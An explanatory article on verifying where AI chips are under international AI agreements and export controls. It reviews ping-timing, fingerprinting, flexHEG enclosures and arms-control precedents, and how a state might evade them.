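# Chip location verification in international AI agreements

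## Why would an AI agreement need to know where the chips are?

Chip location verification means checking where AI chips are. An AI chip is a processor that companies such as Nvidia and Google design for data centres. Developers use thousands of these chips to train AI models and then to run them. People often use Nvidia's H100 as the standard for comparing other AI chips. In the field, "compute" means both the chips and the amount of calculation they do, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. An inspector can check where chips are by walking along a row of servers with a list, or the check can be a remote measurement in which the chip itself takes part.

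Researchers propose checking chip locations as part of international agreements that would limit AI development. Verification means one state checking that another is keeping to an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares states without verification to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both might prefer a deal in which each holds back, but neither can accept one while the other could cheat undetected. The paper cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which the United States and the Soviet Union could conclude only after new ways of verifying missiles gave them more options.

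The United States and China have no agreement to limit AI development, and President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown in September 2026, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). That month, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for handling incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the AI passages of the official September statements, which don't mention chips or their location. In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI but didn't explain how, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

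### From finding the chips to judging their use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how concern about AI risk leads to a need to know where chips are. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on catastrophic risks from AI. It considers a government that cheats on an agreement, with billions of dollars to spend on a forbidden AI project and perhaps billions more to spend on hiding it. A rival would struggle to find the AI model itself, since software is easy to copy and conceal. Chips, however, are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and supply with power, so a government can count them or withhold them.

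The checking state has to find nearly all the AI chips and then establish that those chips are doing something permitted, such as answering users' questions rather than training a large new model. If both steps succeed, too little compute is left for a secret project of the forbidden size.

How many chips the first step can miss depends on the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later draft treaty from MIRI, would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. An H100 working at a realistic 40 per cent of its rated peak performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run at the limit therefore needs about 2.5 billion chip-seconds, which a thousand H100s would deliver in a month and eighty in a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap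 and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide by the research group Epoch AI. A thousand chips is one in twenty thousand of those. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a cheat would need a hundred times as many chips, so the checking state could miss far more. Because its limit is low, the MIRI draft would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

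Many AI agreements depend on knowing where chips are, because inspectors cannot examine the work of a chip they have not found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that its own checks on chip use cover only monitored chips, so they would miss work in a small secret data centre. Of the eight detailed treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations. Some agreements do not need this information, such as promises between states to share what they know about AI risks or to call each other after an incident. What the United States and China have agreed so far is of this kind.

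Knowing a chip's location is never enough, though, because a chip can be exactly where its owner declared it and still be training a forbidden model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats an unauthorised data centre and an unauthorised training run as two different violations. To check for unauthorised training, Scher and Thiergart propose that the owner log what its chips did and the checking side re-run a sample of that work in a data centre both sides trust. The owner would then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult, not least because no such data centre exists. Even a perfect account of the declared chips would not show whether undeclared chips exist.

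Scher and Thiergart also describe a future in which nobody would need to know where the chips are. Every AI chip would carry controls that even a state could not break, and would run only with a licence from an international regulator, which could withhold the licence wherever the chip was. (One proposed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, would seal the chip and a checking processor into a tamper-proof enclosure.) In 2024 they estimated that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because a government has to find them before it can replace them or fit them with new controls. Location would therefore matter during the changeover, even if it stopped mattering afterwards.

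### Why track chips and not data centres?

Scher and Thiergart would watch data centres in any case, but they put more trust in tracking the chips themselves from the factory onwards. Their main reason is distributed training, in which several separate sites work together on one model. The largest AI data centres are hard to miss, and Scher and Thiergart accept that searching for buildings might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

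A training run that needs 100,000 H100s would normally use one or a few sites, because the chips exchange data constantly. A government trying to hide the run could split the chips across twenty sites of 5,000, and Scher and Thiergart argue that it would pay 30 per cent more to do so. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Roughly 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a cluster of this size could be hidden inside an ordinary one. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a facility only above about 10 megawatts, which is more than a 5,000-chip site would draw. AI chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so the same computing power will need less electricity over time.

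In 2024 all this rested on a forecast that distributed training would work at scale. The evidence has since grown stronger. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer who keeps every site within the MIRI draft's 16-H100 allowance and links the sites over ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. The developer uses DiLoCo, a family of methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their results. This greatly reduces the traffic between them. In the simulation, 34 sites with about $31 million of hardware pass 10^25 FLOP within two years. Passing 10^26 takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

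Rahman estimates that splitting a 10^25 FLOP training run across small sites costs about three times as much as training in one place. The resulting model would be only as good as one from a well-designed central run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, because a small site cannot hold a very large model. The estimates for the biggest runs extrapolate well past anything developers have tried. None of this would deter the sort of government Scher and Thiergart have in mind, at least at the lower thresholds.

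Their other two reasons are more practical. The first is that over 80 per cent of data centre power goes to work other than AI. A treaty covering every site above, say, 5 megawatts would send inspectors into hundreds or thousands of buildings, most of them without AI chips and some running classified government networks. The second is that chip-making is concentrated. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced of them. Inspectors at a handful of sites could record each new chip before it was sold.

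A factory record comes too late for chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions then in use. They also doubt that anyone could easily find a chip again after losing track of it, because from a distance it looks like any other computer hardware. Tracking works only if it is continuous, so they pair the factory record with inspections and a registry of owners and sites.

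### The arms-control precedent

States have accepted similar requirements under nuclear agreements. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a hypothetical AI treaty modelled on nuclear practice, adding that it is "not a policy suggestion". Its parties would give every cutting-edge AI chip a unique identifier, tell an international organisation where each chip is, and keep that record up to date. They would also confine data-centre chips to declared sites (factories, data centres, stores and facilities for destroying old chips), with a limited time allowed for transit between them. This rule would make inspection much simpler, because a data-centre chip found anywhere else would be a violation, whatever it was computing.

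These duties all have precedents in nuclear arms control. Under the INF Treaty and the later START I and New START treaties, Washington and Moscow told each other where their missiles and bombers were and inspected each other's declared bases, under quotas of 10 to 28 visits a year. Some of the treaties used serial numbers so that neither side could secretly swap one missile for another, and some allowed certain equipment only in certain places. At three missile assembly plants, thirty foreign monitors lived beside each plant, watched its perimeter and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. New START dropped this arrangement, reportedly because it cost a lot and achieved little.

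The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps comparable accounts of uranium and plutonium in states without nuclear weapons. Baker notes that such declarations help even when the declaring state lies. A rival would have to know about most of Russia's missile bases to prove that a declared total was false, but a visit to a single base may be enough if Russia declares a number for each one. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union refused inspections for fear of espionage, yet it later agreed to disclose where its nuclear weapon bases were, which makes it more plausible that a state would disclose its data centres.

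According to Baker, the strongest of these systems have had no known major failure, but an earlier, weaker one did. The IAEA at first focused on facilities that states had declared, and Iraq nearly built a weapon using secret ones. Governments then gave inspectors wider powers to visit undeclared sites. A chip treaty that checked only declared sites would have the same weakness as the early IAEA system.

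The analogy is weakest exactly where a chip treaty would need it most, in the search for what nobody has declared. Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, and enrichment scatters particles that an inspector can pick up by wiping a cloth over a surface. Chips do nothing of the kind, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that smuggled chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material. They are also far more numerous. The parties to the INF Treaty destroyed some 2,600 missiles, against more than 20 million AI chips in the world today. Missiles belonged to two armed forces, whereas companies own most AI chips, and they resell them and rent them out. (Civil nuclear power, with its private operators, is the closer parallel here.)

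Another difference is that the missile treaties limited the missiles themselves, so a correct count provided most of the evidence needed to show compliance. An AI treaty would mostly limit what people do with chips, so inspectors would need to establish what the chips had been calculating, which nuclear inspectors never had to do. Baker therefore calls verified chip accounts helpful "though not sufficient". Verification is easier for chips in one respect, because their supply chain is much more concentrated than that of uranium.

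### Which country, or which building?

Most of the practical work on chip location aims to enforce export controls rather than international agreements. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Officials enforcing these rules want to know whether a chip sold to a permitted country is still there, and a location accurate to within a few hundred kilometres is often enough to tell them.

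The Chip Security Act, a bill that negotiators in Congress may fold into the annual defence bill, has the same aim. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal whether they were "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". An audit at the buyer's approved site or a remote location check would qualify if it could reveal such diversion.

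When two powers both own chips lawfully, knowing which country a chip is in tells them almost nothing about whether the other is cheating. A Chinese or American government that wanted to cheat would have no reason to send its chips abroad. It would move them from a declared data centre to an undeclared building, possibly in the same city. A measurement that placed a chip within 100 kilometres of Shanghai would be equally correct before and after such a move. The MIRI draft's allowance is 16 H100s, so the checking state would have to notice the loss of a few servers from a hall that holds thousands.

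The two aims do overlap. The MIRI draft also includes export controls to keep chips away from countries that stay outside the agreement, and for that purpose, checking which country a chip is in would work as well for a treaty as it does for American customs law. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the methods it reviews for export enforcement could also help monitor future AI agreements. It classes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and timing a chip's replies to trusted servers as novel but not invasive. States wary of foreign inspectors will prefer the timing method, but it only limits how far away a chip can be, while an inspector can see which building the chip is in.

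## How can a chip show where it is, and what does that prove?

A chip can show that it is near a trusted server by replying to it quickly. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a few thousandths of a second cannot have come from the other side of the world. Computer scientists developed most methods of this kind to check that cloud companies kept their customers' data in the country they had promised. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, Brass and Aarne (2024) worked out how to apply the idea to AI chips, mainly so that officials could catch smugglers. They thought that chip companies could add the method through software alone, and that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

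GPS is far more precise, to within about 3 metres in good conditions, but Brass and Aarne advise against relying on it. Its signals are weak inside data centres, and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that can fake them. A team from the University of Texas once used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course while the ship's instruments showed nothing wrong. A chip's owner can also alter the information used to locate it by internet address or nearby wireless networks, but not the speed of light, which a timed reply depends on.

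### Timing a signed reply

Before any check can take place, the manufacturer gives each chip an identity key. This is a secret number with a matching public number. The chip uses the secret number to sign messages, and anyone who has the public number can check the signature without learning the secret. The checking side also sets up landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. A check then runs as follows:

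1. A landmark generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its identity key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance, which gives a circle on the map that must contain the chip.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

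The random number has to be new every time. If the owner could predict it, the chip could sign it in advance, and the time of the reply would no longer depend on where the chip was.

An unsigned technical outline that is also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the practical details. Each landmark measures the reply time repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result, because network congestion can only lengthen a reply. The owner has to let the landmarks through the data centre's firewall. Most AI chips cannot manage a network connection themselves, so the server's ordinary processor relays the messages. The design must prevent that processor from producing signatures of its own. The checks continue over hours or days so that one odd reading does not lead to an accusation.

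### How far is a millisecond?

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, which gives this limit:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows a distance of at most 150 km. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the figure to 100 km. The smaller figure gives a tighter circle, but it assumes that the signal travelled only through ordinary cable. Radio signals travel faster, so a state with its own radio links could keep a chip farther away than the 100 km figure implies. The 150 km figure is safer for a treaty because no signal can travel faster than light.

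An owner can always delay a chip's reply, which enlarges the circle and may make the chip look farther away than it is. The owner cannot make the chip look nearer, because the chip cannot sign a number that has not yet reached it. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is hardly evidence at all, since a chip that takes 20 milliseconds to answer could be 3,000 km away or next door on a congested line. Brass and Aarne would set a time limit and treat any chip that missed it as possibly in a forbidden place, leaving the owner to arrange a connection good enough for the chip to pass.

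This could be a heavy burden on honest owners, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In Brass and Aarne's example, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. They put the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai at 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At 150 km per millisecond, a reply that slow allows a distance of 53,400 km, more than once around the Earth, so it doesn't rule out any location on Earth. After applying the light-speed limit to real measurements, Brass and Aarne expected that chips in the right place would often fail to prove it, perhaps more than half the time. More landmarks, closer to the chips and directly connected to the owners' internet providers, would reduce the problem.

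Another way to deal with slow networks is to estimate the chip's position. The landmarks first exchange messages over known distances to measure how long a signal usually takes to cover a given distance in that region. They can then convert the chip's reply times into a likely position. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites experiments with errors of around 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. Brass and Aarne cite a typical error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful.

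These results come from devices whose owners were not trying to deceive anyone. Brass and Aarne also describe research in which deliberate delays moved an estimated position by up to 1,000 km, and they warn that unusually fast private lines could distort the estimate. An estimate is good enough to catch a careless smuggler, but a state could manipulate it, so a treaty would have to rely on the maximum distance.

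### Settling the country and settling the site

If a landmark in Denver receives a correct reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. Every point within 600 km of Denver is in the United States, so the chip must be too. The same reply to a landmark in Seoul would not show which country the chip is in, because a 600 km circle around Seoul includes Pyongyang and part of north-eastern China. Where a border is close, the reply has to be faster. Brass and Aarne give the example of Gdansk in Poland, which is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia. A landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the chip replied in less than about 0.67 milliseconds.

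If a treaty requires verifying which building a chip is in, replies must be much faster. A reply in 0.1 milliseconds puts the chip within 15 km of the landmark, and only a landmark in or near the same city could get an answer that quickly. Even then, the chip could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square kilometres, nearly the area of Singapore, so a move across town could go unnoticed.

The time the chip spends signing makes the problem worse, because it is included in the measured time. If the checking side knows exactly how long signing takes, it can subtract that time. If it knows only that signing takes between 1 and 2 milliseconds, it has to allow for the uncertain millisecond having been travel time, which adds 150 km to the radius. To place a chip within 15 km, it would have to know the total delay from signing, the server's processor and the data centre's network equipment to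 within a tenth of a millisecond.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that, in practice, location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres. A landmark server inside the data centre could be much more accurate, but both states would have to trust it even though it sits on one side's premises.

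### What a correct reply proves

A fast reply with a valid signature proves that something holding the chip's identity key was near the landmark at that moment. It doesn't show what the chip was calculating, who was using it or where it went between checks. It proves that the chip itself was there only if the key has never left the chip. If a state extracted the key, it could put a copy on an ordinary computer in the declared data centre and use that computer to answer every challenge while the AI chip worked somewhere else. The signature would be valid and the timing correct, so nothing in the reply would reveal the deception.

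How likely this is depends on who owns the chip. Scher and Thiergart assume the most capable kind of state attacker, with the chips in its own buildings and unlimited time to work on them. Nvidia's H100 already contains an identity key, but in 2024 they judged that existing chips were probably not secure against such an attacker, partly because nobody seemed to have tested them rigorously enough. They estimated that better chips would take at least two years, including time for extensive testing and for each side to confirm that the other had not built in a secret weakness. Replacing a large share of the chips in use would then take more than another year.

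Those first two years have passed, and the weakness remains. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, cite an August 2025 Nvidia white paper on Confidential Compute, the security system that supplies the keys on Nvidia's chips. By their account, Nvidia did not design the system to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. The white paper covers both the H100's generation and its successor, Blackwell. One response is to seal the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. Another, which Tee and Happel propose, is to identify the chip without a key.

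### Fingerprints instead of keys

No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and Tee and Happel use the differences as a fingerprint. The AI chips they study are graphics processing units (GPUs), which contain many small processors that work in parallel. Their program makes these processors race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The order in which they reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the numbers they read form the fingerprint.

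Each chip needs many fingerprints, because its owner could record a single one and replay it. The program therefore starts from a number, called a seed, that the landmark supplies. The seed determines which parts of each processor join the race and how long they wait, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a chip goes on sale, the manufacturer or a regulator would run the program on it with many secret seeds and store the results. Later, a landmark would send the chip an unused seed from this set, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the stored one.

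Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips that they rented online. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. Eight of every ten runs served as the stored record and the other two as the later check. They identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time when they matched a single run against the records, and every time when they took the better match from two runs. Because they tested so few chips, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that perfect score extends down to 98.5 per cent. In another test, with eight chips and 16 seeds, the fingerprints changed clearly from one seed to the next.

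The experiment shows that the differences between chips are real and that software can measure them, but a treaty would need much more. Picking the right chip out of 24 is much easier than picking it out of the millions in use, and Tee and Happel expect that larger numbers would require more runs at both stages. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives temperature changes, restarts, transport by lorry or years of wear. At the experiment's eight runs per seed, recording enough fingerprints for one check a day over five years would occupy each chip for nearly twelve hours. Chips already in use would have no record until someone found them and made one.

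Timing is a harder problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. The checking side can subtract the expected running time, but only if it knows that time very precisely and the owner cannot shorten it. A state that found a way to finish 1 per cent sooner would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 km. Tee and Happel recognise this danger but give no figure for how much the running time varies. They also accept that the method fails if a state can simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without the chip. They suggest developing many different programs of this kind and holding some back, so that a state that had defeated all the known ones could still fail the next check. For now, fingerprinting might show which chip answered, but it cannot replace a quick signature for measuring distance.

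### From smugglers to states

The most extensive comparison of location methods concerns smuggling and appears in *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It covers five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS and the ping method. To be effective, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

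The CSET researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it should detect. Physical inspections never detected more chips per dollar than the ping method. Feldgoise still said that the ping method has serious limitations, and the researchers recommend supplementing it with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious readings.

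Companies are already using the technique. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks where chips are. The software measures communication delays and collects data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, or about one in 200 of the world's frontier AI chips. The software relies on signed statements that work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News.

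None of this shows that the ping method would work between rival states. Export enforcement can succeed while missing many chips. Feldgoise describes its purpose as finding leads and disrupting large smuggling rings, and says preventing all smuggling would be impossible. But a treaty with a low limit on training could fail if a thousand chips went missing. Smugglers also work for profit, so a check that raises their costs may put some out of business, whereas a government determined to hide a project would pay. Scher and Thiergart therefore want verification to make cheating vastly more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

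Brass and Aarne similarly distinguish attackers by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. They place the harder cases of treaty verification in the most demanding class, where the hardware or software has to be provably secure. They still think an imperfect check is worth having, since even a capable attacker has to keep up the deception and may make a mistake. This argument is somewhat persuasive for treaties, because a state that cheats in secret strongly wants to avoid being caught.

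The cost comparison is the least transferable of the CSET results. It measures how many diverted chips each method finds per dollar, and a ping system finds none if someone at the declared site answers the pings with copied keys. An inspector who counted the chips there could still discover that some were missing.

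## How do hardware proposals use location, and could rival states trust them?

A state that copies a chip's identity key can defeat the ping method, so treaty partners would need chips that keep the key secret even from their owners. Two sets of proposals describe such chips, but location is a minor function in both because the designers mainly want to check or control what a chip computes.

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the earlier proposal, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's software is genuine and up to date, including its firmware, the low-level code that runs the hardware. It could also require an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator must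 periodically renew. The chip would not run without valid software and any required licence. Will Knight reported in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (2024) that an international regulator could issue the licences.

The module would also let the chip make attestations, which are signed statements about itself that others can check. A developer could use them to show how much computation a training run took, without revealing the model or its data. CNAS argues that governments could then agree to limits they would otherwise reject as impossible to check or too intrusive, and could adjust the rules faster than a body like the IAEA can.

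The report's summary calls for a way to track who owns each chip and, where necessary, for inspections to check for tampering, but it does not list location among the module's functions. A regulator could withhold a licence wherever the chip was, but it would need a reason, such as a failed location check.

CNAS expected export enforcement to come first and international agreements later. It estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. Only a few allied countries would have to cooperate, because they control the supply chain for advanced chips. This helps with export controls, but an agreement with China would also need China's consent.

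### What flexHEG adds

The flexHEG design goes further by sealing the whole chip. Aarne also helped write this proposal, in three reports for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure that would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this second processor, so it could record what the chip does and sign claims about it. Guarantee processors in different enclosures could combine their records, which would let a developer prove that a model took less than an agreed number of FLOP without giving the exact figure.

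If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper response wipes the secrets on both processors, including the key that signs claims. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think that an agreement which only verifies what chips have done would need just an enclosure that permanently shows signs of tampering, as long as a state could not tamper with large numbers of chips unnoticed. Chips that have to enforce rules in future also need the self-destruct feature.

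Checking location requires very little of this, since a chip only has to prove its identity. The enclosure protects the key the chip uses to do so. If a state broke in to copy the key, the tamper response should erase it first, so a valid reply would be much better evidence that the chip itself had answered.

The enclosure does not make the timing more precise, and Petrie and colleagues expect that a check will usually show only which country a chip is in. They suggest that a landmark could itself be a flexHEG device, which might provide a server that both states trust inside one side's data centre. Somebody would still have to confirm which building the landmark was in and that it had stayed there.

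Another flexHEG function may be better at revealing whether chips have left a site. The guarantee processors can check how chips are connected, so an operator could prove that all the chips it bought for one data centre are on the same network. A chip moved across town would be missing from that network, unless its owner had run a fast cable between the two buildings.

David Dalrymple, who developed the original flexHEG concept, wanted chips to enforce agreed rules by themselves, so that no authority would need to know where they were or who owned them. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think this is probably infeasible for early versions. They doubt that anyone could justify so much trust in the hardware without long experience of using it. Inspectors would therefore have to examine some of the enclosures and would need a record of where to find them.

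### How much would a chip have to reveal?

States may not want to disclose exactly where their chips are, and a flexHEG device could limit what a check reveals. The device, rather than the landmark, could send the message and time the reply, then work out its own approximate position. It would not have to tell the landmark which chip it was. It could then sign a statement that it was in an allowed area and reveal nothing more. The checking state would have to trust the device's clock, because a slow clock would make the landmark seem nearer than it was.

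When the landmark does the timing, the device can make the measurement less precise by waiting before it replies. If a chip replied to a landmark in Denver in 1 millisecond, it would have to be within 150 km. If the same chip waited another 3 milliseconds, the measurement would show only that it was within 600 km. That would still prove that the chip was in the United States but reveal much less about where.

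Both options suit export controls better than a treaty, because a chip in a secret Chinese data centre could truthfully report that it was in China. To detect such a chip, a treaty would have to limit the allowed area to the declared sites and use landmarks close enough to distinguish those sites from nearby buildings. The device could still avoid revealing which declared site it was in.

### Who controls the landmarks?

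A chip subject to location verification keeps working whatever the result, whereas a location restriction makes the chip limit its own operation unless a landmark's reply shows that it is in an allowed place. Such a restriction could help with what *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls the "missing chips problem", in which a government reports chips as missing when it has really moved them to a secret data centre. The chips would be of little use to the government if they could not reach an authorised landmark from there.

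A restriction also gives whoever runs the landmarks a great deal of power. An operator could disable every chip that depended on its landmarks by no longer answering the chips' messages. If each message identified the chip that sent it, the operator could single out one company or laboratory. Owners could block a shutdown order, but they cannot force a landmark to reply.

Petrie and colleagues suggest making the messages anonymous, so that a landmark's operator could not tell which chips to ignore. They acknowledge that the operator could respond by refusing to answer anonymous messages. The network address of an anonymous message might also show which data centre sent it.

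They also suggest that chips should trust landmarks belonging to several states. If only one of those states has to answer, a government could put its own landmark beside a secret data centre and keep the chips there running. If all of them have to answer, any one state could shut the chips down. A majority rule would avoid both problems, but with only two rival blocs it would need a neutral party that both trusted. Petrie and colleagues propose flexHEG because they think such a party would be extremely hard to find.

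Some researchers want much stronger controls that do not depend on location. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each checking for an up-to-date authorisation. This would make the chip far harder for its owner to free from outside control, and therefore more alarming to a state that did not issue the authorisations.

Rival states should find verification easier to accept than restriction. A hostile landmark operator could stop an honest owner from proving where a chip was, but the chip would keep working, and an inspector could visit to check its location.

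### Could both sides trust the hardware?

A state that owns a chip may fear that the manufacturer has hidden a way to spy on its use or turn it off. A rival state may fear that the owner has broken the chip's protections, or that the manufacturer has helped the owner cheat. This last possibility matters especially to China, because American companies design most of the AI chips in American data centres. If Nvidia registered an ordinary computer's key as belonging to an AI chip, the computer could answer pings while the real chip ran elsewhere. No enclosure around the chip would prevent that. Existing attestation systems already depend on trusting the manufacturer, as Sylvain Bellemare notes in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024).

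Aarne and Petrie consider several ways to produce hardware that both sides could trust. The quickest would be to let foreign experts examine an existing design. Commercial chips are a poor choice for this, because companies rush them to market and plan for less determined attackers. Open-source security processors such as OpenTitan would be easier to check, but even experts who had the full design could miss a subtle flaw. Aarne and Petrie cite two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, which some people suspect the National Security Agency of deliberately weakening. Publishing a design also does not prove that the factory followed it, so both sides would have to watch production.

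The states could instead develop a new design together and justify each choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie think this may be especially necessary for the enclosure. Engineers can prove mathematically that some software and chip logic is correct, but physical defences are much harder to check that way.

If the two sides could not work together, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither side could then produce a false claim using only its own processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest, purely as an illustration, that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost. For an H100 at about $31,000, that would add about $1,500. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers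 would tolerate an added cost of 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Using two processors, one from each bloc, would still require an enclosure that both sides trusted, although Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Either bloc might also design its processor to disagree on command, locking the other side's chips and creating the kill switch that their owner had wanted to rule out. Countries outside the two blocs would have to trust them not to collude.

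Any of these options would take years. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to build it into all leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the transition would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Fitting new parts to existing chips would be faster, for example by replacing the component that connects a chip to the network, but those parts might be easier for an owner to separate from the chip.

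Another approach would leave the chips unchanged. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that uses separate, single-purpose checking devices in data centres, along with a data centre that both sides have verified. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, also proposes a system that rival states could add to existing equipment. These schemes would depend less on the chip manufacturer, but they could check only the data centres the other side knew about.

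### From export controls to a shared system

Petrie and colleagues sketch a path that begins without a joint project between rivals. Companies improve chip security to protect valuable AI models, and the United States requires similar features in data centres abroad that use its chips. Engineers find and fix flaws as the hardware is used more widely. Later, perhaps after a serious AI incident, the major powers agree to limit AI development and extend the system to their own data centres. They share design documents, take sample components apart to check them, and begin work on an internationally approved replacement. Petrie and colleagues accept that the early system would not be fully trustworthy, because its chips would have been made without international oversight, and see it as a temporary measure.

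China has already opposed the first steps. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged risks of tracking and backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. American proposals to track exported chips appear to have added to China's concerns, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia responded that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and that adding them would be a bad idea.

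Supporters of tracking reply that it differs from a kill switch. Transformer points out that timing a chip's response requires neither a backdoor nor a way to turn the chip off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that, under the Chip Security Act, companies would hold the location data and would alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

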